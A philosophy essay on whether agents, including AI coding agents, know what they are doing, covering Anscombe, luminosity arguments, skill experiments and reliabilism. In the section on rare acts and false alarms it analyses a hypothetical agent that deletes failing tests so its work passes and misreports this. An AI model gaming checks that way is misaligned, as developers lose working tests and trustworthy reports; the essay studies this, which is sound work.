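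In another case, which Beddor and Pavese take from Mele and Moser, a nuclear reactor is about to explode. Fred can prevent this only by entering a ten-digit code that he doesn't know. He types the first ten digits that come into his head and, against odds of ten billion to one, they are right. He intends to enter the correct code and he enters it, but not intentionally. On Beddor and Pavese's theory, he isn't in control, since he neither knows that he is entering the correct code nor knows how to enter it.

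In Beddor and Pavese's third case, Artemis takes careful aim at what looks like a deer but is a papier-mâché statue. Her arrow goes through the statue and hits a real deer behind it. Her belief that she was shooting a deer was true and justified, but she didn't shoot the deer intentionally. They conclude that control requires knowledge.

These cases support the part of the theory about know-how better than the part about knowledge. Fred lacks both, so his case can't show which one matters. The klutz may well know that he is tumbling, but he exercises no know-how. Artemis is an expert shot, but her expertise explains only why she hit the statue, not why a deer happened to be behind it. Someone who held that a person is in control whenever her know-how explains her success could reach the same verdict on all of these cases without mentioning knowledge.

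Beddor and Pavese argue against explanations that leave knowledge out. If control is the ability to adjust what one is doing so that it goes to plan, they reply, then it requires successfully monitoring what one is doing, and it is natural to think that such monitoring just is knowing what one is doing. This is plausible for people but much less so for machines. A thermostat monitors the temperature and adjusts the heating, yet hardly anyone thinks it knows that it is heating the room. A coding agent that reruns a test and revises its edit is monitoring in some sense, but their argument can't settle whether that monitoring amounts to knowledge, because that is what is in dispute.

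They also appeal to the American Model Penal Code, under which guilt can depend on whether a person acted knowingly. But the code requires only recklessness or negligence for some offences, so it gives little support to a general link between culpable action and knowledge.

One of Beddor and Pavese's replies to an objection matters more for AI. In the example, a drug has paralysed a patient's hand, and his doctor tells him that it will wear off at noon. The doctor has read the wrong chart but happens to be right, and at noon the patient clenches his fist. He couldn't have known beforehand that he would be able to, but Beddor and Pavese say he can know it while clenching, because he feels his hand closing. So on their account, feedback can help make practical knowledge possible. A coding agent's nearest equivalent to that feeling is the output from its commands, and using that output wouldn't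 automatically count against its having practical knowledge. But the more its knowledge rests on reading the output, the less the agent differs from an outsider who reads the same output.

### Belief, intention and what is happening

Small and Wolfson's argument works only if a representation can both guide an action and amount to, or at least support, knowledge of it. Philosophers disagree about whether a single mental state could do both.

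David Velleman and Kieran Setiya thought it could, because they took an intention to be a kind of belief. As Russell presents the view, to intend to be baking bread is to believe that one is baking bread. This would explain both of Anscombe's claims, because the belief helps to produce the baking, and the baker forms it by considering whether to bake, without looking for evidence that she is baking.

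But H. P. Grice objected that this makes deciding look like wishful thinking. Before the baker decides, she has too little evidence that she is baking, because she hasn't started. Her desire to bake then leads her to believe that she is baking. Velleman answered that the belief is self-fulfilling, because it causes her to bake and so provides its own evidence. Rae Langton replied that this is still a leap of faith, since she has the evidence only after she has formed the belief.

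Setiya argued that know-how makes the leap reasonable. A baker who knows how to bake bread is entitled to form the belief without prior evidence, but someone who has no idea how to bake is not. Russell objects that a man can sensibly intend to dance the tango at his wedding before he knows how, and that the intention may lead him to take lessons. This objection counts against a general rule about intentions, but it has little force against a rule restricted to what a person is doing now, because someone who can't yet dance the tango shouldn't believe that he is dancing it.

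Russell's other objection is more serious. Suppose a baker knows how to make bread and how to make a cake, but can't do both at once. Her know-how equally supports the belief that she is making bread and the belief that she is making a cake, so it doesn't seem able to justify the first just because she would rather have bread. Setiya could perhaps reply that her know-how entitles her to form either belief, because whichever she forms will come true, and that her preference determines which one she forms. This reply helps only if it can be reasonable to choose a belief, which many philosophers deny.

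Some intentions also seem to come without the belief. Russell imagines someone who thumps his television to repair it while fairly sure he is making it worse.

A language model's plan resembles Velleman's self-fulfilling belief in one respect. When a coding agent writes "I will swap the day and the month", the sentence becomes part of the input for the model's next steps, so it can help make itself true. But this can also happen in a system that has no beliefs. Setiya's point about know-how applies here too, because an agent can announce a repair just as fluently when it doesn't know how to do it.

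Campbell holds that an agent's practical knowledge lies in her intention, not in a belief. This sounds impossible if knowing something always involves believing it, so Campbell adopts John Hyman's account of knowledge, on which to know a fact is to be able to use it as one's reason for doing, believing or wanting something. Campbell adds that different states can give a person this ability. For example, a person's belief that the pangolin is endangered lets her use that fact as a reason for giving money to a wildlife charity. Her intention to go to the bar lets her use the fact that she is going there as a reason for checking her wallet.

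She offers two pieces of evidence. If someone asks why she is going to the bar, she replies that she owes a friend a drink, which is a reason for going and not evidence that she will get there. And if she absent-mindedly walks home with her housemate instead, she will explain afterwards that she meant to go to the bar, not that all the evidence had pointed to her going there.

This account avoids the charge of wishful thinking, because an intention needs no evidence. But a person can intend to go to the bar while walking in the wrong direction, so her intention alone doesn't enable her to use the fact that she is going there as a reason. Something must connect the intention with what she is doing, and know-how is an obvious candidate. Campbell leaves open exactly how an intention supports the ability to use the fact.

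On Sarah Paul's more ordinary explanation, an agent infers what she is doing from her knowledge of her intention and from background knowledge, for example of her own abilities. An onlooker can't easily do the same, because he doesn't know her intention in the way she does. A coding agent may well be able to make this inference, at least where its plan is in its input. But on Paul's view, unlike Anscombe's, the knowledge doesn't help to produce the action, and the agent's know-how is just one more fact for her to reason from.

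The question of how much an agent can know without looking arises for all of these accounts. In one of Anscombe's examples, she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She says her knowledge would have been the same even if something had been wrong with the chalk and no words had appeared. But Anscombe also summed up her view in the words "I do what happens", and Özaltun argues that it is a mistake to read the blackboard passage as limiting practical knowledge to anything less than what happens, such as what the agent intended to write.

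In a 2004 essay on Anscombe, Richard Moran explained her phrase about causes as meaning, roughly, that an agent's knowledge makes her action intentional under a particular description. This may be right, but it doesn't explain how an agent writing on a board could know that words are appearing there. She would have the same aim under the same description even if the chalk left no marks.

Anscombe's remark about knowing one's way about suggests how skill could fill this gap. A person who is good at writing on blackboards exercises her skill on the chalk and the board rather than on her intentions. She presses harder when the chalk skips, for example. If she has knowledge in exercising that skill, it should be knowledge of what is happening on the board as well as of what she means to do. But her knowledge then depends on the chalk. If the chalk stops marking and she doesn't notice, she doesn't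 know that she is writing, even if everything seems to her exactly as it does when the chalk works.

For a coding agent, the difference is between knowing "I am trying to fix the date parser" and knowing "I am fixing the date parser". If practical knowledge covered only the agent's intention, the agent could have it even while all its edits were failing to save.

### What an AI system would need

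If know-how is to give an AI system knowledge of its own action, the argument from non-accidental success, together with Beddor and Pavese's requirement that the knowledge come from know-how, gives four conditions:

1. The system represents what it is doing, under the description in question.
2. It knows how to do it.
3. Its know-how explains why it is succeeding.
4. Its know-how also explains why it believes that it is doing it.

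A coding agent could fail any one of these and still write a true sentence about its work.

The agent would fail the first condition if the sentence expressed no representation of the repair. For instance, the surrounding program might display "Fixing the date parser" automatically whenever a request contains those words. The agent might also represent its work under a narrower description. If it represents only that it is making a test pass, it doesn't know by exercising its skill that it is fixing the parser, even if it is. Its choice of words wouldn't show which of the two it represents, because it could have learned to call one by the other's name.

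The second condition fails if the agent pastes in a correction that the developer supplied and couldn't have repaired even a slightly different parser. It represents what it is doing, and the parser gets fixed, but the developer's know-how did the work. (It may still know how to apply a correction that someone gives it, and so may know that it is doing that.)

An agent that has the know-how can still succeed by luck. Suppose it repairs an old copy of the parser, believing it to be the current one. An unrelated script then happens to copy the repaired file over the current one, and the program starts reading dates correctly. The edit was skilful, but the third condition fails because the agent's skill doesn't explain why the program now works, just as Artemis's skill doesn't explain why there was a deer behind the statue.

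The fourth condition is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. An agent might repair the parser expertly but copy its account of the repair from the developer's request, in which case its know-how would explain only the repair. Ann's belief that she is walking to the store comes from the same plan that guides her steps. In a trained network, editing code and describing edits could be separate abilities, with descriptions that usually match the edits because the two matched in the training text.

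Researchers could test whether a single representation guides both an agent's edits and its account of them by altering the agent's written plan partway through its work and leaving the request unchanged. If the edits and the account both changed to fit the new plan, that would be some evidence of a shared representation, although the agent might instead edit according to the new plan and then describe its edits by reading the transcript, as anyone else could. If only the account changed, the agent would be describing a plan that it wasn't carrying out.

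## Skilled action without knowledge of it

If Anscombe was right that anyone who does something intentionally knows they are doing it, evidence that a coding agent repairs parsers intentionally would also be evidence that it knows it is repairing them. If she was wrong, the agent could repair a parser skillfully and intentionally without knowing that it was doing so.

### The carbon copier

For many years most philosophers of action thought that Davidson had refuted Anscombe with one example. A man writing on a stack of paper and carbon sheets presses hard because he wants to make ten legible copies. He has no confidence that the marks are reaching the bottom sheet. Davidson thinks that if they are, he is certainly making ten copies intentionally, although he neither knows nor believes that he is.

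Michael Thompson and Will Small reply that it matters what the man can do if the tenth copy comes out blank. Normally he would check the stack, take out the good copies and write again on the remaining sheets. If he can do this, he is making ten copies the whole time, just as someone can be driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn. He can know that he is making them without knowing whether one attempt will be enough.

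But perhaps he has only one attempt. Thompson compares this to buying a lottery ticket. The man may hope for ten copies and get them, but on this view he doesn't make them intentionally, just as a lottery winner doesn't win intentionally. So Thompson and Small think neither version is a case of intentional action without knowledge.

Their verdict on the single attempt conflicts with what most people say. Piñeros Glasscock surveyed people online about cases with this structure, and they generally judged that the person acts intentionally and without knowledge. He doesn't readily share that intuition, and he thinks defenders of Anscombe may discount it because the case is so unusual.

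A better objection, from Kirley, is that the lottery comparison confuses flukes with surprises. In a game where a player picks a number from one to six, rolls a die and wins unless her number comes up, she will probably win and won't be surprised, but she doesn't win intentionally. Kirley thinks the copier is like the nervous dancer from the previous section, whose success surprised her. If all ten copies come out, that is because he is good at making carbon copies, and he could do it again with a similar stack, whereas the lottery winner has no such ability.

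This objection works only if someone can know how to do something without knowing that she knows how. Kirley's example is Michelle, who hasn't practised the piano for a long time and wonders whether she still knows how to play the *Moonlight Sonata*. She sits down to find out and plays it through. Her wondering seems sensible, but it would have been irrational if knowing how always came with knowing that one knows how.

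A defender of Thompson and Small could say that Michelle finds out as she plays, so at each bar she knows that she knows how to play that bar. Kirley answers that Michelle might brace herself for a wrong chord and then hear the right one. He also imagines a deaf pianist who may play just as skilfully as Michelle but won't learn whether she still knows the piece until a friend listens to a recording and tells her. So whatever Michelle learns by listening to herself is not part of what makes her playing skilful.

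Kirley allows for exceptions. A teacher who demonstrates the sonata to a student needs to know that she can play it, because a botched demonstration could leave the student worse off. A coding agent that promises a developer a repair may be in a similar position. It could know how to make the repair without knowing that it knows how, but in that case it shouldn't promise to make it.

Even the copier with one attempt knows that he is writing, pressing hard and trying to make ten copies. Davidson himself thought that anyone who acts intentionally must know what she is doing under some description. Beddor and Pavese similarly suggest in a footnote that the copier needs to know only that he is doing something that might produce ten copies. Both proposals give up Anscombe's claim that a person knows her action under every description under which it is intentional.

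### The absent-minded driver

Sarah Paul offered a different kind of counterexample in 2009. A driver who has taken the same route many times signals to turn left out of habit, without realising it. Paul suggests that the driver signals intentionally but doesn't know that she is signalling.

One reply is that knowledge needn't be conscious. People know their own phone numbers while thinking about something else, and the driver might likewise know that she is signalling. But as Paul describes the case, the driver could find out only by looking at the dashboard, and someone who already knew wouldn't need to look. A defender of Anscombe would do better to deny that the signalling is intentional. If a passenger asked her why she was signalling, the driver might say, "I didn't realise I was", and Anscombe took that kind of answer to show that an action isn't intentional.

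Paul concludes that there is no interesting necessary connection between acting intentionally and knowing what one is doing. But people usually do know, and on her view they infer it from their intentions. For example, someone who has decided to walk to the library knows that she intends to go there, that she can walk and that she generally does what she decides to do, so she can infer that she is walking there. She needn't make the inference consciously or watch her feet for evidence.

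This account fits both counterexamples well. The copier knows what he intends but not that he will succeed, so he can't infer that he is making ten copies. The driver signals from habit, so she may not have made a decision from which to infer anything.

Piñeros Glasscock argues that the account faces a dilemma, which he calls "alienation or regress". The worry about alienation is that if a woman has to infer that she is walking to the library, she knows about her walk much as a well-informed observer would. She has better premises than a stranger, but she still has to find out what she is doing. The worry about regress is that inferring is also something a person does. If she needs a second inference to know that she is making the first, she will need a third to know that she is making the second, and so on. Paul could perhaps say that people make these inferences automatically and needn't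 know that they are making them. This would stop the regress but leave the worry about alienation, which will trouble only those who already think that knowledge of one's own action must be of a special kind.

### The argument from luminosity

Since defenders of Anscombe can dismiss odd examples, Piñeros Glasscock tries to refute her with general principles about knowledge. He adapts an argument that Timothy Williamson published in 2000 against the idea that some conditions are luminous. A condition is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is in it.

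Williamson argues that a person can feel cold without knowing it, even though feeling cold seems like a state people always know they are in. Suppose someone sits outside on a cold morning while the sun slowly warms her. Her feeling of cold fades so gradually that she becomes less and less sure whether she still has it. At some point she still feels cold and believes that she does, but the same belief would be false a moment later. Williamson concludes that the truth of her belief depends too much on luck for it to be knowledge.

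In Piñeros Glasscock's version, Hades orders Sisyphus to mop the floors of the Underworld with water from the river Acheron. The water is clean at noon but gets steadily dirtier, and by midnight it is much filthier than the floors. Hades will punish Sisyphus if he stops while the water is still clean enough or carries on after it isn't. Sisyphus is an expert mopper and knows it. One day he defies Hades and mops without a break until midnight, paying close attention throughout. He is certain at noon that he is cleaning the floors and certain at midnight that he is not.

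The argument uses two principles. The first is a version of Anscombe's claim, that if Sisyphus is cleaning the floors intentionally, he knows that he is cleaning them intentionally. The second, called a margin-for-error principle, holds that if he knows this at one moment, he is still cleaning them intentionally a millisecond later. He can't tell two neighbouring milliseconds apart, so if he had stopped cleaning by the second, he could have been right at the first only by luck. In Beddor and Pavese's reconstruction, the reasoning runs as follows:

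1. At noon, Sisyphus is cleaning the floors intentionally.
2. By Anscombe's claim, he knows at noon that he is cleaning them intentionally.
3. By the margin for error, he is cleaning them intentionally one millisecond after noon.
4. By Anscombe's claim, he knows this one millisecond after noon.
5. By the margin for error, he is cleaning them intentionally two milliseconds after noon.

Repeating the argument for each of the roughly 43 million milliseconds between noon and midnight leads to the conclusion that Sisyphus is cleaning the floors at midnight, when he is actually covering them with filth. One of the principles must therefore be false, and Piñeros Glasscock rejects Anscombe's.

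This resembles the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap of sand into something else. But under the margin-for-error principle, a millisecond can make the difference between cleaning and not cleaning; Sisyphus just can't *know* that he is cleaning right before he stops. Srinivasan (2013) defends Williamson's argument in *Are We Luminous?*, but reports that most of his critics still attack this principle. They say that it sets too high a standard for knowledge, or that it needs further assumptions like those behind the heap paradox.

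Other objections appeal to special features of action. One is that Sisyphus may still be cleaning at midnight, though unsuccessfully, as long as he intends to clean. Piñeros Glasscock replies that intending to do something isn't enough to be doing it. Someone in a desert can't be crossing a road if the nearest one is many kilometres away, whatever they intend, and a friend who said she was cleaning her apartment with mud would have to be joking.

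A subtler objection is that Sisyphus's intention determines what he is doing. On this view, he will stop intending to clean when the water gets too dirty, and his belief will change at the same moment, so it can never be false. Piñeros Glasscock replies that an intention to clean can gradually become a mere hope of cleaning, and Sisyphus may not be able to tell which he has. A commentator on the American Philosophical Association's blog (2018) raised a related doubt about applying principles from knowledge of the outside world to knowledge of one's own actions, because coming to know what one is doing may affect what one does. The published version of the case guards against this by having Sisyphus concentrate the whole time.

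If the argument works, it also threatens Davidson's weaker claim that people know their intentional actions under at least one description. Suppose a blindfolded volunteer keeps trying to move her finger while a drug gradually paralyses it. "Moving my finger" seems to be about the most basic description of what she is doing, and at some point she will be moving it without knowing that she is. She might still know that she is trying. But imagine a worn-out patient who has agreed to keep moving her finger for as long as she can and slowly falls asleep. Her trying fades into an idle wish, and near the end she may be trying without knowing it.

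### Beddor and Pavese's reply

Beddor and Pavese accept the margin for error and agree that the version of Anscombe's claim in this argument is false. But the argument stops after one step if it uses their Epistemic Condition, which doesn't require Sisyphus to know that his cleaning is intentional. At noon Sisyphus is cleaning intentionally, so he knows that he is cleaning. By the margin for error, he is still cleaning a millisecond later. But it doesn't follow that he is still cleaning *intentionally*, so we can't apply the Epistemic Condition again.

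The margin-for-error argument could be repeated if the action were one that people can only do intentionally. Anscombe thought there were such actions, including greeting someone, so Beddor and Pavese construct a case against themselves. Diogenes's job is to greet souls as they step off the ferry to the Underworld, one a minute from nine in the morning. His greetings get feebler all day, and he doesn't greet the last soul at midnight. Suppose that greeting is always intentional. Then Diogenes greets the first soul intentionally, and so he knows that he is greeting someone. By the margin for error, he greets the next soul too, and the same reasoning applies to that greeting. Repeating it leads to the false conclusion that he greets the last soul.

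To avoid this, Beddor and Pavese deny that any action is essentially intentional, meaning intentional whenever anyone does it. They describe a traveller, Glen, whose taxi driver mischievously tells him that the local greeting is a wave with the left hand, which is an insult there. Glen tries to wave with his left hand at a new acquaintance, but he mixes up left and right, waves with his right and so greets her correctly. Beddor and Pavese say that he intends to greet her and does, but doesn't greet her intentionally, because he succeeds by luck and doesn't know how to greet people there. They suggest that Anscombe's observation was that greeting someone requires an intention.

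They accept that, on their position, there is a last moment at which Sisyphus is cleaning intentionally. A millisecond later he is still cleaning, but no longer intentionally, even though his strokes, aim and attention may be unchanged. Any sharp boundary in a gradual process sounds strange, so the oddity alone isn't a serious objection. It is harder to accept their explanation that his cleaning stops being intentional because he no longer knows that he is cleaning. Someone who doubted that intentional action requires knowledge would have no reason to believe this.

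Piñeros Glasscock has since answered them in *Are We Agentially Luminous?*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he now thinks his argument never needed essentially intentional actions and can start from a weaker premise. A weaker premise might be enough because the reasoning about Sisyphus would still hold if he cleaned intentionally whenever he cleaned at all on that one day, even if other people sometimes clean floors by accident.

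Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis, in *Essentially Intentional Action*, defend essentially intentional action, which Beddor and Pavese reject. They concede that ordinary words like "thank" can describe accidents. Someone who holds up a sign in Japanese, thinking it says something rude, may have thanked her enemy by mistake. But they argue that *intentionally* thanking someone is essentially intentional. It makes no sense to say, "I was walking intentionally, but I wasn't intentionally walking intentionally."

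If they are right, the Epistemic Condition isn't weaker than the principle it replaced. When Sisyphus is cleaning intentionally, he is also intentionally cleaning-intentionally. The Epistemic Condition then requires him to know that he is cleaning intentionally, and the step-by-step argument from noon to midnight applies again. Their argument relies heavily on how odd certain sentences sound, and a sentence may sound odd because nobody has any use for it. But they also looked for a case in which someone does something intentionally but is only accidentally doing it intentionally, and couldn't construct a convincing one.

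Baron-Schmitt and Schultheis reject even the weaker link between action and knowledge, using an example that doesn't depend on split-second timing. A woman's house has run out of water, so she goes outside on a pitch-black night to operate the pump. She knows how to operate it, and it is working. But her only reason for believing that it works is that her landlord, who often lies, told her so. It seems that she is intentionally replenishing the water supply without knowing that she is. Someone can be replenishing a supply without ever finishing the job, but that doesn't show that she knows she is doing it, because with a broken pump she couldn't even have started.

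### Skills that often fail

In *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, Shepherd and Carter (2023) think the Sisyphus case has a weakness. Sisyphus's control over the cleaning shrinks as the water gets dirtier, so a critic could say that by the time he no longer knows he is cleaning, he is no longer cleaning intentionally either. Shepherd and Carter prefer examples in which the agent has full command of her skill but still often fails.

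Their main example is the baseball player Albert Pujols. A batter gets a base hit when he hits the ball into the field and reaches at least first base before the defenders can stop him. In 2003 Pujols did this in 35.9% of his official turns at bat, compared with 26.3% for the average major league player. Shepherd and Carter think that he got many of his 212 hits that season intentionally, because they came from years of practice and superb control. Yet even if he believes as he swings that he is getting a hit, he doesn't seem to know it, because he fails nearly two times in three.

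Shepherd and Carter conclude that intentional action tolerates more risk of failure than knowledge does. They don't think this depends on any one theory of knowledge. On Ernest Sosa's theory, for instance, a belief is knowledge if it is true because of the believer's reliable competence. Shepherd and Carter suppose that such a competence would have to be right about nine times in ten, far more often than Pujols gets a hit.

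The example is also a problem for Small's account, on which someone doing something intentionally knows that only an accident would stop her from succeeding. When a fielder catches the ball, it is hardly an accident that Pujols has failed. Pavese has suggested that agents in such cases know something about probabilities, for example that they are fairly likely to succeed. Shepherd and Carter reply by describing a pessimistic basketball player who thinks she has a 25% chance of making a shot when her real chance is 50%. Her belief is false, but if she makes the shot, she seems to make it intentionally.

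Baseball may not be the best example. Kirley points out that in many sports the right action depends on what an opponent is about to do, which a player usually can't know. If Pujols's hit gets past the fielders partly because they happened to be standing elsewhere, it may not be fully intentional. But Shepherd and Carter also give examples without an opponent. A golf professional sinks an eight-foot putt a little more than half the time. Someone cracking an egg tries not to let any of it run down the side of the bowl, and she often fails. When she succeeds, she does so on purpose and by skill, though she could hardly have known beforehand that she would succeed.

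Defenders of Anscombe can say that she knows she is cracking an egg carefully, and that "cracking it without a spill" describes a result she hopes for. This reply is natural for one egg but becomes less so as people get better at the task, because a cook who succeeds 80% of the time surely avoids spills intentionally, and 80% still seems too low for knowledge. John Schwenkler accepts some exceptions to Anscombe's claim but calls them "decidedly unusual". Shepherd and Carter's examples suggest that exceptions are common wherever a task is hard.

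A coding agent that fixes half of the difficult bugs it attempts might fix one through skill and still not know, while making the edit, that it is fixing the bug.

### What skilled people misreport

The philosophers' examples are mostly imaginary. Psychologists have compared what people do with what they say they are doing and found large gaps, even when people do the task well.

Logan and Crump (2010), in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists*, had typists type single words while a computer showed the results on a screen. The computer sometimes inserted an error into a correctly typed word and sometimes corrected a mistyped one. When the researchers asked about errors, the typists' answers tended to match the screen, and they took the blame for inserted errors and the credit for corrected words. But their typing slowed after they hit a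 wrong key, even if the computer had corrected the word, and it didn't slow after an inserted error.

Logan and Crump infer that typists detect errors in two ways, one based on what appears on the screen and the other on their keystrokes. The typists relied mainly on the screen when reporting errors. So a typist's nervous system can register a mistake and adjust her typing in response, while she sincerely says she made none.

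Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit Knowledge and Motor Skill*, studied people catching balls. To catch a high ball, a person watches it and moves so that her gaze keeps tilting upward, but more and more slowly. If her gaze starts to drop, the ball is going to land in front of her. Most people couldn't say how their angle of gaze would change during a catch, though they used it to decide where to run. Many couldn't recognise the correct description even right after catching a ball, and some confidently chose a description of what would have made them miss.

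In an earlier experiment on a much simpler skill, *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) asked people to draw straight lines on a tablet. A mirror hid their hands and showed them only the line, which a computer tilted left or right by up to 10 degrees. People kept the visible line straight by steering their hands the other way. When asked which way their hands had moved, they gave directions much closer to straight ahead than the true ones.

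These people all knew what they were doing under its ordinary description, such as typing a word, catching a ball or drawing a line. They were wrong about how they were doing it, much as a language model's account of how it adds two numbers can be wrong. Most of this evidence is consistent with Anscombe's claim, because nobody in the drawing experiment was *intentionally* steering her hand to one side. Similarly, a catcher who has no idea that she catches by making her gaze rise at a decreasing rate isn't doing that intentionally.

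The typists are a harder case. A typist who has just typed a word correctly did so on purpose, yet she may say she got it wrong if the screen shows an error. She answers after typing the word, so she may have known what she was typing at the time and then changed her mind when she saw the screen. But if she did know, her knowledge was weak enough for one wrong letter on a screen to overturn it.

The experiments therefore count against treating an agent's false account of how it acts as proof that it doesn't know what it is doing. A catcher who misdescribes her gaze still knows that she is catching a ball, and a coding agent that misdescribes how it found a fault might still know that it is repairing a parser. The typists' results suggest a different worry, that the agent's reports may rest on output anyone else could read. The typists relied largely on the word on the screen when they reported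 what they had typed, even though the slowing of their own fingers was better evidence.

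## Self-knowledge as reliable detection

A typist who isn't looking at the screen might find herself believing that she has made a mistake whenever her fingers slow. If she is nearly always right, reliabilists would say that she knows she has made a mistake, even though she can't say where the belief comes from. They think knowledge depends on how a belief arises, not on whether the believer can defend it.

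### Armstrong's self-scanning mind

Frank Ramsey proposed, in a note published in 1931 after his death, that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and obtained by a reliable process. Alvin Goldman gave the best-known version of the idea in 1979, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes it in detail. Goldman was explaining justified belief, which most philosophers take to be one ingredient of knowledge. He noticed that perception, memory and good reasoning give people justified beliefs, while guesswork and wishful thinking don't, and suggested that this is because perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He left the required proportion of true beliefs vague, but it has to be well above half.

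David Armstrong compared knowledge that doesn't rest on inference to the reading of a good thermometer. The temperature causes the reading, and the reading can be trusted because it reliably matches the temperature. He gave a similar account of self-knowledge in *A Materialist Theory of the Mind*. On his view, the mind scans itself, so that a mental state causes a belief about that state. According to *Introspection and Distinctness*, Armstrong insisted that the belief and the state are different things and used this to argue that introspection can go wrong.

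Philosophers call this an inner-sense theory because it treats introspection as a kind of inward perception. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Inner Sense Theory* (2015) traces the idea to John Locke, who wrote about the mind's perception of its own operations. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich later proposed a simple mechanism for it. If someone believes that it is raining, the mechanism copies that belief and puts "I believe that" in front.

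A coding agent could have a mechanism like this. Suppose the internal state that represents the file it is editing also causes it to produce the sentence "I am editing the date parser". If the sentence expresses a belief and the mechanism seldom errs, a reliabilist will say that the agent knows what it is editing. The agent needn't have decided anything for reasons, so detection is the easiest of the three routes for a machine to take. It is also the easiest to test, because researchers can compare the agent's reports with the facts, though they still have to decide how to score the comparison.

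### Rare acts and false alarms

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test, instead of repairing the program, in 2% of its runs. After each run the developer asks whether it deleted a test. If it did, it admits this 90% of the time. If it didn't, it wrongly says that it did 5% of the time. These figures are invented, but they would look respectable in a real evaluation. In 1,000 runs they give the following results:

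| | Deleted a test | Didn't delete a test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent says it did | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Agent says it didn't | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The agent gives the right answer in 949 runs out of 1,000, or about 95%. But when it says that it deleted a test, it is right only 18 times out of 67, or about 27%. False alarms outnumber true reports because the agent deleted no test in the great majority of runs. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem, since an agent that always answered "no" would be right 98% of the time without detecting any deletions.

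The 27% also depends on something that has nothing to do with how the agent detects its deletions. If the same agent moved to a job where it deleted tests in half its runs, about 95% of its "yes" answers would be true. To reach even 90% in the original job, it would have to cut its false alarms from 5% to about 0.2%. Developers who train models to confess to misbehaviour face this difficulty whenever the misbehaviour is rare. (A "yes" is still worth having, since it raises the chance of a deletion from 2% to 27%, and the developer can then look.)

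When this agent truthfully reports that it deleted a test, it is unclear whether it knows that it did. Its answers about whether it deleted a test are right 95% of the time, but its "yes" answers are usually false.

### Which process is being rated?

This is a case of the generality problem. Each belief has a particular cause, which happens only once. Only a *type* of process can be reliable, and every cause belongs to many types. *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (Conee and Feldman, 1998) describes a woman who looks out of her window, sees a maple and believes that there is a maple near the house. She has used vision, which is fairly reliable. She has also identified a maple from a maple-leaf-shaped visual experience, which is more reliable. And because the window has glass in it, she has classified a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable.

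Conee and Feldman set three conditions on a solution. It must follow a general rule instead of picking whichever type gives the answer we want, it must give sensible verdicts, and it must not bring in other ideas about justification, for example by counting "believing on good evidence" as a type of process. They call the prospects of meeting these conditions "worse than bleak".

Some reliabilists answer that every theory of justification has this problem, because each has to say what a belief is based on, and that raises the same difficulty. Others look to ordinary language. Martin Jönsson showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers largely agreed about how the characters had done so. This helps less with language models, because people have no settled way of describing how a network arrives at a sentence about itself.

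Jack Lyons's proposal is more promising here. He judges the reliability of the procedure the mind actually runs, together with the conditions that affect it, such as the lighting when someone identifies a tree. For a language model, these conditions might include the wording of the question and the length of the transcript. Researchers can vary these conditions and can examine a network's internal workings far more easily than a person's.

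But even this proposal gives the wrong result for the agent that deletes tests, if one procedure produces both its answers. That procedure is right 95% of the time, so a true "yes" would count as knowledge even though nearly three in four of its "yes" answers are false. A reliabilist would do better to define the process type by both the procedure and the answer. Conee and Feldman object to classifying processes by the beliefs they produce, because two people can believe the same thing, one for good reasons and the other for bad ones. That objection doesn't apply here, since those two people would have used different procedures.

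The same issue arises in experiments where researchers add the activation pattern for a concept to a running language model and ask whether it notices anything. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, report that models can detect that something odd has happened even when they can't reliably identify the concept, and that they tend to make up a common, concrete one. A model that answers "Yes, I notice a thought about apples" may therefore be decent at detecting the change but poor at naming the concept, so a single figure for its "introspection" would not be informative.

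*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives a reason to expect more results like this: a network trained to report one of its internal states may well use parts that extract only the information needed for that report. Such a network could have several separate detectors, or just one, and its success in reporting one kind of state would be little evidence that it could report another.

### True reports that nothing present causes

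Suppose an AI agent reports what it is doing by copying the title of a developer's request. If it does what the title describes in 98 sessions out of 100, its reports will be true 98% of the time. Judged only by the proportion of true reports, copying counts as reliable, even though it seems a hopeless way for the agent to find out what it is doing.

Training could also produce accurate self-reports that don't depend on the behavior they describe. Suppose developers successfully train an agent to run the tests before it finishes and, separately, to write "I run the tests before I finish". The sentence is true in every session, but the habit doesn't cause the agent to write it. If a later update removed the habit, the agent would go on writing the same sentence.

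Armstrong's account rules out the trained sentence as introspection, because the state has to cause the belief about it. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees in a room that is always at 20 degrees is never wrong, but it isn't measuring anything. Robert Nozick's version of reliabilism also excludes the trained sentence, since he required that a person wouldn't have held the belief if it had been false. Ernest Sosa and others instead require that the belief would be true if the person held it. The trained sentence might meet that condition, provided the agent couldn't easily have lost the habit.

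It seems that such a report could sometimes express knowledge. People can know their blood group from a card, without detecting it themselves, because the card records the result of a blood test. The agent is in a similar position if the developers wrote its sentence after watching it run the tests in thousands of sessions, but not if they wrote it only in the hope that the agent would run them, even if it later does. A fixed sentence could at best cover lasting habits. An agent that learned by rote to say "I am fixing the date parser" would soon be wrong, because its work changes.

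### Reliable without a reason to trust oneself

In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to reliabilism with the example of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant. Norman has no evidence that clairvoyance is possible or that he has it. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. The belief is true and reliably formed, but BonJour thinks Norman isn't justified in holding it, because from his own point of view it might as well be a hunch.

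Keith Lehrer's Mr Truetemp is a closer match for a machine. A surgeon has secretly implanted a device in his head that measures the temperature and makes him believe whatever it reads. He is always right about the temperature and has no idea why. Lehrer says that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature. Olsson's *Reliabilism* lists both cases among the standard objections to the theory.

A language model whose reports about its own activations were always right could be just like Truetemp, except that it would be detecting its own internal states instead of the temperature. Reliabilists have several replies to such cases, and the replies don't all have the same implications for AI.

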